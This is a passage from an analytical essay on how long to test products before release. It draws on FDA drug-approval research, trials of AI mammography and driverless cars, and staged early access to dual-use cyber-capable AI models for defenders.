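In both studies, though, drugs that reached the United States soon after their launch abroad had more reported reactions. During the years of the drug lag, American officials could watch what happened to British patients before deciding. Some of the safety Americans got from delay therefore depended on people in other countries being exposed to the risks first, and it disappeared once the United States began approving drugs first. Regulators can't all get this benefit by waiting for each other.

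Studies of this sort must also account for the fact that reviewers often spend longer on drugs that worry them, which can make fast review look safer than it is. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, examined how soon after approval drugs received an FDA safety warning or were withdrawn. Among 260 recent drugs, those in the agency's expedited programs reached one of these outcomes sooner, but so did those whose review had lasted more than 400 days.

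### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had far more safety problems later. They counted withdrawals and new boxed warnings, the most serious kind of warning on an American drug label. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published a correction a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both versions:

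| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original share with severe safety problems | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Corrected share | 15 percent of 88 drugs | 5 percent of 226 drugs |

Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, and said the FDA's own records had missed several too. The corrected shares come to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. Researchers at the FDA also doubted that a more careful review would have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority drugs and drugs with a boxed warning from the start had more safety problems later, but little else in the review files predicted these problems.

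*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) revisits the subject with more years of data. After the law took effect, a priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the law. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about seven times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, and about three times the odds of a new boxed warning, compared with other drugs. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing known risks. If so, some of these drugs deserved approval but reached doctors with poor instructions.

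Holidays are a better test than review deadlines of whether rushed approvals cause harm, because difficult drugs may take until the deadline anyway, but a drug doesn't become more difficult because Christmas is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported hospitalizations and deaths, even though they were no more novel than others and companies had not timed their applications to take advantage of the rush.

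Cohen and colleagues estimate the harm at 1,400 to 9,000 lives a year, a rough figure that excludes any benefits from the drugs. They point out that if regulators are usually too strict, even a careless December approval could help patients on balance. Careless approval is still a poor way to correct excess caution, and the finding is a warning to anyone setting deadlines for AI reviews. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or looking again at drugs approved in busy periods before making the decision final.

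### Why these findings can all be right

These studies address different questions. Olson measured harm per drug, and she says that any added risk must be weighed against the benefits. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved at different points before and after the same deadline. A priority drug approved in the fourth month had a shorter review than one approved in the sixth, yet it belongs to the group with fewer problems. Their result is therefore evidence against rushing to meet a deadline, but it provides little evidence about whether reviews should be short.

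Suppose that faster review brings 100 drugs to patients a year earlier and that each saves 100 lives a year, for a gain of 10,000 lives. Suppose it also lets through one bad drug, which kills 2,000 people before its maker withdraws it. Reports of adverse reactions would rise, and the bad drug may well be one approved just before a deadline, but the policy would still save a net 8,000 lives. If that one drug were instead as widely used as Vioxx and killed 40,000 people, the policy would cause a net loss of 30,000 lives.

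The number of withdrawn drugs is a poor measure of harm because the total harm depends heavily on how many people took them. *How Safe Are New Drugs?* reports that companies withdrew for safety reasons 39 of the 1,310 drugs approved between 1980 and 2021. Counts of boxed warnings have the same defect, and studies disagree on whether the warnings became more common after the 1992 law. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant change in their rate. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports a rise but does not establish the cause. A summary by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, puts the share of drugs that were withdrawn or given boxed warnings at 21.2 percent before the law and 26.7 percent after it.

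### Selling a drug on an early sign that it works

Accelerated approval changed how much evidence officials needed, whereas user fees changed how long they spent reviewing it. The FDA responded to the AIDS protests of the 1980s by reviewing AIDS drugs first. In 1988 it set up a faster development route for drugs for life-threatening and severely debilitating diseases that had no satisfactory treatment, and in 1992 it added accelerated approval.

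Under that rule, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) credits this route with introducing treatments that are now essential, such as pembrolizumab for advanced melanoma and lung cancer.

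The full record is mixed. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 51 had passed the confirmatory stage, 23 were still waiting and 16 had been withdrawn. Evidence showed longer survival for 27 uses but not for 30, and the effect on survival was not yet known for the other 33. So at least 24 of the 51 passed without showing that patients lived longer, which is possible because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate, such as the time until the tumour starts growing again.

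*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* goes back to 1992 and finds a similar proportion, with longer survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. A drug may still help patients even if its trial shows no survival gain, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which hides part of its effect.

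The same study helps to estimate the harm of waiting for proof. Drugs that prolonged life took a median of 2.15 years to go from accelerated to full approval, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. If the FDA had required the confirmatory trial first, patients would have waited up to about two years longer for the drugs that prolonged life. The wait might have been shorter, because a company that can't yet sell its drug has a strong reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients join a trial more readily when it is the only way to get the drug.

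Once a drug is on sale, that pressure eases. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third of them past the planned completion date. Withdrawals could also be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Its confirmatory trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the maker contested its removal.

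Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report on progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approval faster. These changes keep early access while shortening the time that a useless or harmful drug stays on sale. They address the weakest part of the original rules, which left the company in charge of producing evidence that could end its own sales.

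### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since taken further steps to shorten reviews and reduce the trial evidence it requires. In June 2025 it announced a voucher for drugs that serve national priorities, meant to cut their review from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. That November its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products, described an approval route for treatments tailored to very few patients, such as a gene edit designed for one child. A company could win approval with a plausible biological mechanism and good results in a handful of people. In February 2026 they wrote that the agency would by default require one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence for new drugs, instead of two such trials.

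The voucher goes well beyond the older studies, which compared reviews of about 31 months with reviews of about 17. Very fast review is possible when enough people work on one application, as the FDA showed with the first Covid-19 vaccine, but the evidence on deadlines suggests that a two-month limit without extra staff would be dangerous. Moving from two trials to one is a bigger change. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in a single trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two trials. Supporting evidence can make up for part of that difference if the FDA is strict about what counts. The results will take a long time to appear, since half of all boxed warnings in the data that PNHP summarises came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years.

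### Approval as a source of trust

The calculations so far treat testing as a burden that patients bear to avoid bad drugs. The best defence of approval is that testing also makes good drugs more useful. Daniel Carpenter has argued that the FDA's reputation helps create the market for medicines. A doctor can't tell from a few patients whether a new drug works, and has good reason to ignore the manufacturer's claims. If doctors trust the regulator, they can prescribe a new drug soon after it appears.

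The number of patients who take the drug, *N* in the formula, depends partly on the approval process. A hypothetical drug would save 1,000 lives a year if every suitable patient took it. With an extra year of testing, half of them take it, and it saves 4,500 people over ten years, including the year of delay. Without the extra testing, it goes on sale a year sooner, but wary doctors give it to only a fifth of suitable patients, and it saves 2,000 people over the same ten years. The gap would narrow as doctors learned from experience, but their patients would bear the risk while they learned.

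In a 2020 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared European and American regulation of coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold a heart artery open. European rules let companies sell a new stent with much less clinical evidence than the FDA required, so stents generally reached European hospitals first. Grennan and Town found signs that European doctors were still learning which new stents were good after launch, whereas American doctors already had the trial results. They then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would do the most good overall. The American requirement was statistically indistinguishable from that amount, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

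That is good evidence that the benefits of strict testing can outweigh the harm from the delay, though it covers only one type of device and the estimate of the best level of strictness depends on the model. The FDA's critics can still object that doctors could have the same information if the agency published its verdict and let companies sell the product regardless. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs for uses the FDA has never endorsed. But companies pay for large trials mainly because they cannot sell without them. Before 1962, when companies could sell drugs without such trials, many of their drugs turned out not to work.

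### What the drug record supports

The drug record as a whole supports paying for more reviewers and ending the long waits of the 1980s. The gains from doing so were probably larger than the harm, although a single popular drug could have done enough harm to make that uncertain. The case for hurrying decisions to meet a deadline is much weaker. There is a good case for releasing drugs on weaker evidence when patients are dying and have no alternative, provided that somebody makes the company finish its trials. The same leniency is hard to justify for drugs like Vioxx, which have adequate substitutes and will be taken by millions of fairly healthy people.

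Faster approval also makes it more valuable to notice mistakes early. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to monitor drugs already on sale. Doernberg and colleagues found no clear overall change in how soon the agency acted on safety problems. But among drugs that needed action within five years of approval, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. If someone had established the danger of Vioxx in half the time, roughly half of its victims would have been spared, without delaying any other drug.

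## How much testing is worth its delay

Counts of the lives lost to slow or hasty drug approval rely on hindsight. Someone deciding whether to test a product for longer has to weigh a delay that is certain against a fault that may not exist. This calculation is simple, and it suits AI systems that are of little use to attackers, such as mammogram readers and driverless cars. It works less well for a dual-use model, because attackers adapt to whatever the developer does.

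### Two rules

Let *B* be the number of lives a product would save over its time in use, *p* the probability that it has a serious fault, and *H* the number of people the fault would kill if nobody noticed it before release. Releasing the product is better than never releasing it if

*p* × *H* < *B*

Usually the developer can also test for longer and then release. Let *b* be the number of lives the product would save each day, *D* the length of the test in days, and *c* the chance that the test catches a fault that is there. Releasing now saves *B* − *pH* lives on average. Testing first loses *bD* lives to the delay but leaves only the faults that the test misses, so it saves *B* − *bD* − *p*(1 − *c*)*H*. Subtracting the first total from the second gives *pcH* − *bD*, so the test is worth its delay if

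*p* × *c* × *H* > *b* × *D*

In a hypothetical example, an AI system would save 3 lives a day. A 60-day test would have a 70 percent chance of catching a serious fault that would otherwise kill 50,000 people. Whether or not the fault exists, 180 people would die because of the delay.

| Probability of a serious fault | Lives the test saves on average | Lives lost to the delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
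| 2 percent | 700 | 180 | Test |
| 0.5 percent | 175 | 180 | Nearly even |
| 0.2 percent | 70 | 180 | Release now |

The break-even probability is *bD* ÷ *cH*, or 180 ÷ 35,000, which is about 0.5 percent.

A product can pass the first rule and still need more testing. If the fault probability is 2 percent, releasing the untested system would kill 1,000 people on average but also save about 5,500 over five years. Releasing it is clearly better than refusing it, but testing it first saves another 520 lives. So a developer who shows only that a system's benefits exceed its risks hasn't shown that it should be released immediately.

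The second rule assumes that the test never fails a sound product. If the test has a 1 percent chance of doing so, and the regulator then rejects the product permanently, testing causes another 55 deaths on average and the break-even point rises to about 0.7 percent.

### When to stop testing

Tests usually find the most obvious faults first. Suppose the first 20 days of the 60-day test have a 50 percent chance of catching the fault, and the other 40 days raise this only to 70 percent. If the probability of a fault is 0.5 percent, the first 20 days of testing save 125 lives on average, while the delay loses 60. The remaining 40 days save 50 and lose 120. The full test is not quite worth its delay, but a 20-day test is. People who argue only over whether to test can overlook a shorter test like this one.

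A clean result also makes further testing less valuable. Of 10,000 systems with a fault probability of 2 percent, 200 are faulty. The full test catches 140 of them, leaving 60 among the 9,860 that pass, or about 0.6 percent. A second 60-day test, if it were just as good at catching the remaining faults, would save about 213 lives, while the delay would result in 180 deaths. A third would save only 64. In practice, a repeated test tends to miss the same faults, so even the second is worthwhile only if it is designed to catch different ones.

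### The number nobody knows

A developer can often estimate the daily benefit and the length of the test, but the fault probability is much harder to estimate. For drugs, it is about 3 percent, based on the long record of safety withdrawals. A new type of AI system has no such record, and compiling one would take a long time. To be 95 percent confident that the fault probability is below 0.5 percent, an analyst would need to see about 600 comparable systems with no serious faults.

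The decision doesn't require an exact probability. Two experts who put it at 1 percent and 5 percent disagree by a factor of five, but both should want the 60-day test. If they say 0.2 percent and 2 percent, and the decision-maker trusts them equally, the average is 1.1 percent, and the test is still worth doing because it saves 385 lives. It is therefore best to work out the break-even probability first and then ask the experts whether their estimates are above or below it.

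Choosing a pessimistic value for every unknown can badly distort the result. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) cite a case in which analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency multiplied high-end values for several factors, and the combined estimate lay beyond the 99th percentile of the actual risk. In the invented example, doubling both the probability of a fault and the deaths it would cause raises the test's value from 70 lives to 280, which reverses the decision.

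Someone who thinks killing a person is worse than failing to save one can state that judgement as a single weight on the deaths a fault would cause. A weight of 1.5 lowers the break-even from 0.51 to 0.34 percent. Viscusi and Zeckhauser use a weight of 1 because they want to maximise a patient's chance of staying alive.

### Should deadly diseases have a looser standard of proof?

The usual standard for drug trials gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They concluded that 2.5 percent is far too strict for some and too lax for others.

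An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives the full calculation. They measured the harm of wrongly refusing a drug by the severity of the disease it treats. Using American health statistics for 2010, they added the number of deaths to the years people lived with disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. For wrongful approval, they applied the same measure to the harm done by medical treatment in general, which came to 0.07 per patient. Refusing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer refusing a good drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one.

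Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm done during the trial. Patients who receive a useless drug suffer its side effects, and each extra patient in the trial makes everyone else wait longer for a drug that works. They assumed that the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would do 4 percent as much harm as never approving a good drug. They set every drug's chance of working at 50 percent, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

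| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9 percent |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6 percent |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1 percent |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3 percent |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3 percent |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2 percent |

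In the 2019 article the best standard is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

If a drug has a 50 percent chance of working, the best pass mark is *s*/2 − ln(*r*)/*s*. Here *s* is the average score of an effective drug, measured in standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in the result), and *r* is the harm of wrongful refusal divided by that of wrongful approval. For pancreatic cancer, *s* is about 2.8 and *r* about 10, so the pass mark is roughly 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. The pass mark for prostate cancer is stricter mostly because the trial is larger. Nearly four million Americans had the disease, which justifies recruiting more patients to make both wrongful approval and wrongful refusal less likely.

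The results are therefore a weaker criticism of the FDA than they may seem. For common diseases, Montazerhodjat and Lo would have companies run larger trials than usual. For almost every disease, their trials would have less than a 2 percent chance of rejecting an effective drug, whereas ordinary trials accept a 10 to 20 percent chance.

If half of the drugs tested work, about 22 percent of those that pass the looser standard for pancreatic cancer would be useless, compared with about 3 percent under the usual standard in a trial that detects 90 percent of effective drugs. The best standard also depends heavily on the assumed share of drugs that work. If that share is 60 percent, the best standard for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. A drug could then pass after doing slightly worse than the comparison treatment, so there would seem to be little reason to run the trial.

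Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Should we accept higher p values than 0.05 for new cancer drugs?*, objected to a companion paper that applied the same method to cancer. They pointed out that the formal standard covers only one source of doubt. About a third of cancer drugs are approved without a comparison group, and two-thirds are approved on a surrogate endpoint. Even among drugs that work, the gains are often small. Across 71 approvals for solid tumours, the median gain in survival was 2.1 months. Given this article, it is a little surprising that Prasad co-authored the FDA's one-trial policy nine years later.

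The calculation counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm of refusing an effective drug, which is a serious problem when the drug's benefit is small. If a pancreatic cancer drug would relieve only a fifth of that burden, *r* falls from 10 to 2, and the best standard for a trial of the same size is about 12 percent. The result is the same if the drug's side effects are five times worse than the average for medical treatment, as they could well be for chemotherapy. A standard of 12 percent is still much looser than 2.5 percent, which supports taking severity into account, but the calculation does not justify adopting 27.9 percent as it stands.

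FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion article, praises Montazerhodjat and Lo's work but objects that they leave out the drugs that companies never develop because trials are too expensive. They may therefore understate the harm of caution, especially where they call for bigger trials.

Kennedy-Shaffer (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, defends the fixed standard as useful, despite the common complaint that it is arbitrary. One advantage is that a company knows the pass mark before the trial and cannot bargain for a lower one after a disappointing result. A regulator could keep this advantage while varying the standard by disease if it published each standard in advance. The FDA now varies the standard to some extent, case by case. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that the agency already accepts a higher risk of failure for patients with few treatments, but finds it hard to explain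 why the rules differ between drugs.

The FDA has since moved towards doing this openly. Its draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) describes 2.5 percent as the almost universal standard in conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, it also describes pass marks that minimise the expected harm from both mistakes, given how serious the disease is and whether patients have other treatments.

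### Learning from use

The two rules don't account for what people learn by using a product after its release. Viscusi and Zeckhauser illustrate the value of this learning with a patient who needs treatment twice. The old treatment works half the time. The new treatment's success rate is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so its chance of working the first time is also 50 percent. A patient who takes the old treatment twice can expect one success on average.

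A patient who starts with the new treatment can do better. If it works, it is probably one of the good ones, and the patient uses it again with a two-thirds chance of success. If it fails, the patient goes back to the old one. This strategy gives 1.08 successes on average, 8 percent more than using the old treatment twice. The advantage grows with more rounds of treatment or if other patients can learn from the result. A regulator choosing between two products with the same expected risk should therefore prefer the less familiar one, as long as the decision can be reversed.

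People often choose a known risk over an uncertain one that is probably lower. Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two chemicals used in medical scans. The old one killed 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, though some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. The two were otherwise identical, yet 57 percent of the judges chose the old one, and most of them said a known risk would mean less legal liability. That choice may make sense for a company afraid of lawsuits, but on the best estimate more patients would die.

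Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that waiting makes sense if a short test would settle the question. Their case for early release concerns rare harms, which may show up only once many people use the product. They argue that if regulators hardly ever have to withdraw a drug, they are almost certainly being too strict.

That argument depends on regulators being willing to withdraw a product if new evidence suggests it is unsafe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that agencies dislike correcting their mistakes. They give the example of Avandia, a brand of rosiglitazone that stayed on sale in the United States after Europe withdrew it over evidence linking it to heart attacks. The value of learning also disappears if the maker cannot withdraw the product, as with an open-weight model.

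Learning from early use can also be unfair to the first users. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine an existing drug that is certain to score 70 and a new one that is equally likely to score 58 or 80. The first person to take the new drug loses one point on average, but the next person gains an average of five by knowing which drug is better. Medical ethics generally forbids giving a patient the worse option for the sake of others, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept that early users should themselves expect to benefit. A developer can avoid part of this problem by running an AI system alongside the existing service and comparing their answers before anyone relies on the AI.

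### Mammography: three years for one more result

A large Swedish trial shows how these considerations apply to a real AI system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and was used to determine whether one or two radiologists should read the image.

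| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group also needed 44 percent less reading work, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Many screening programmes are short of radiologists, so a programme that waits for better evidence may not be able to offer two attentive readers in the meantime.

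The rise in the trial's detection rate from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is not the best guide to the benefit. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. These extra cancers alone would have raised the detection rate to about 78 percent, even if just as many cancers had appeared between screenings. Some of these extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. It is somewhat reassuring that the software improved detection of invasive cancers but not of those still confined to where they began, which are more likely to be harmless.

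Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure, because screening either missed them or took place too early to detect them. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. By a standard calculation, a trial would need well over a million women to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true 12 percent reduction, so waiting for such a trial would take many years.

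Researchers assigned the last woman to a group in December 2022 and published this result in January 2026. A rough calculation suggests that withholding the software for those three years would have been hard to justify. Suppose a programme screens a million women a year, the reduction is real, and a tenth of the cancers avoided would have been fatal. The software would save about 21 lives a year, so a three-year delay would lead to about 63 deaths. If the software were instead as harmful as this one appears to be helpful, and nobody noticed for five years, it would cause about 105 deaths. Even a trial certain to reveal the fault would be worth a three-year delay only if the probability of a fault were above 60 percent.

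The calculation is crude, and a worse fault is possible, but a radiologist still read every image and a hospital could switch the software off. Useful evidence was also available before the final result. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and false alarms did not increase. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the result made a serious loss of detection unlikely. Other programmes could reasonably have been allowed to adopt the software at that point, under close monitoring, while the trial continued to follow its patients.

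The software also changes during a long trial. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for version 1.7. The two versions did about equally well on cancers that appeared between screenings. If regulators required a new five-year trial for each version, hospitals would always be using outdated software. A quick comparison on stored images can show whether an update is clearly worse, but not how radiologists will respond to it.

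Software that does well on stored images may still not work well in a particular hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammogram reader in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, it caught 54 percent of cancers, compared with 44 percent for the first radiologist, although it cleared slightly fewer healthy women. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a possible cancer. A longer study of old images might never have revealed this, so a short trial run in the hospital can be more useful than many extra months of laboratory testing.

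### Driverless cars: slightly safer now or much safer later

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, tried to estimate the harm of waiting for driverless cars to become nearly perfect. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They simulated hundreds of futures with different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. The long-term difference was often more than half a million lives.

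Releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers saves some lives immediately, and experience on the road may help engineers make them much safer sooner. The second effect can be far larger. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving, cars that were 10 percent safer would save about 400 people a year, while cars that were 90 percent safer would save about 3,600. Getting the better cars a year sooner would therefore save about 3,200 more people, as many as the early cars would save in eight years. But if an early crash turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by a year, the loss would be just as large.

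In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating and expanded to more cities, so the backlash did not stop the technology as a whole.

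Waymo's cars now appear to be much safer than RAND's early-release standard requires. Waymo researchers found that, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The company's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90 percent. These are a company's findings about its own product, and they mostly come from a few warm cities, so they may not hold on icy roads or for other manufacturers.

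The figures are also stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident for every 80 million miles, so even 127 million miles without one could be luck. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are less deadly than human drivers would take about 240 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 11 years to cover that distance. No regulator could reasonably demand such a test before release, and the cars' software would have changed many times by the end of it.

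Waymo's record suggests that a company can start with a small service in a few places and gather evidence there without waiting for near perfection. It does not prove that RAND was right about cars that are only 10 percent safer. Cities that still keep such cars out can now estimate the harm of delay from existing technology. In a city with 50 road deaths a year, cars that did a tenth of the driving would save about four people a year if they reduced deaths as much as they seem to reduce serious injuries. To be worth the delay, another year of testing would have to offer a realistic chance of preventing more deaths than that.

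## Who should get a model that can both protect and attack, and when

Longer testing cannot settle whether a dual-use model will do more good than harm, though it can show whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver. Dual-use models differ from drugs in several ways.

A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers harms patients and staff who may never have used the model. A regulator who weighed benefit against harm for each user, as drug regulators do, would miss most of the damage.

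Attackers also adapt, so a developer can learn little from a quiet trial release about what will happen after a public one. Criminals can switch tools or targets within days of the announcement. Drug trials are a good guide to what happens after approval because blood clots behave the same way before and after it.

The developer of an open-weight model permanently gives up the power to withdraw it, monitor its users or improve its safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. Merck, by contrast, could withdraw its painkiller Vioxx.

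Refusing to approve an AI model also achieves less than refusing to approve a drug. When the FDA refuses a drug, Americans generally cannot buy the same molecule from another company. But a few months after a government blocks one company's AI model, a competitor may release a similar one, possibly as a free download.

A developer or regulator has to decide who gets access and in what order, as well as whether to release the model at all. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. The balance depends partly on who can use the system, how easily they can modify it and how the developer releases it, all of which the developer controls until it publishes the weights.

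### A bank, an attacker and a head start

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses the decision with an economic model in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. If the developer gives its AI model to the bank first, the bank has a *head start*, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. The bank can then remove flaws before the attacker begins searching.

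A head start helps only to the extent that the bank uses it to make repairs, which cost money. Much of the harm from a break-in may fall on customers, so a bank that doesn't have to compensate them will probably make fewer repairs than they would want. In Gans's model, the bank's liability for the harm determines how hard it works during the head start.

Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, because an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry to find a flaw first. As an invented example, suppose that moving from half to full liability makes the bank spend another $10 million on repairs. If the attacker carried on as before, expected harm would fall by $15 million. But the attacker searches harder, so expected harm falls by only $8 million, and the stricter rule results in a net loss of $2 million.

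This matters less with a longer head start, since the bank does more of its work before the attacker gets access. Gans finds that liability should stay the same or rise as the head start gets longer, and that full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But a longer head start also makes everyone else wait longer for the AI model, so a shorter one with partial liability may be better overall.

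Withholding a model, staging access to it and releasing it immediately can each be the best choice. The more the public would gain from wide availability, the stronger the case for a short head start or none. Withholding makes sense when most people would gain little and a break-in would do great damage. Gans also finds that when AI improves both sides' searches, staged access is the best choice in more situations, but the head start need not be longer, presumably because the bank can do more in the same time. The analysis assumes that the bank starts with little exposure to attack, so it applies less well to a hospital running old software full of flaws.

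### What a head start does to 1,000 flaws

Early access helps much more when repairs are fast. Suppose a bank's software has 1,000 flaws and the bank gets a new model 12 weeks before attackers do. If the bank repairs 10 percent of the remaining flaws each week, 282 are left when attackers get the model (1,000 × 0.9¹²). If it repairs 3 percent a week, 694 are left.

The chance of a break-in does not fall in proportion to the number of flaws, because an attacker needs to find only one. The table shows that chance for an attacker who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given flaw, and for one who has a 5 in 1,000 chance.

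| | Flaws left | Chance of a break-in, ordinary attacker | Chance of a break-in, better attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 1,000 | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| 12 weeks, repairing 3 percent a week | 694 | 50 percent | 97 percent |
| 12 weeks, repairing 10 percent a week | 282 | 25 percent | 76 percent |

Even the faster bank gets only modest protection against the better attacker. The slower bank would need about 42 weeks to reach 282 flaws, so faster repairs could help it more than earlier access to the model.

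The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers add when they change the software. If 20 appear each week and the bank repairs 3 percent of its unrepaired flaws weekly, the number left settles at about 667, however long the head start lasts. If it repairs 10 percent, the number settles at 200. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study of how flaws arrive, attract attackers and get repaired, concludes that defenders must speed up both discovery and repair to stay ahead of attackers who use AI. A model that only helps find flaws can give maintainers more to repair without giving them more time to do it.

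### The defenders left outside

Giving some defenders early access to a model leaves others waiting. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. The R Street Institute, an American free-market research organisation, reports that the number later grew to 200 and objects that the programme favoured large, well-known companies. GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, quotes the US Federal Reserve's vice chair, Michelle Bowman, as saying that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos.

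People outside the programme still get some of the benefit. When a browser maker in the programme fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But nobody in the programme will fix the software a small bank wrote for itself, and criminals can attack that bank with older tools while it waits for access.

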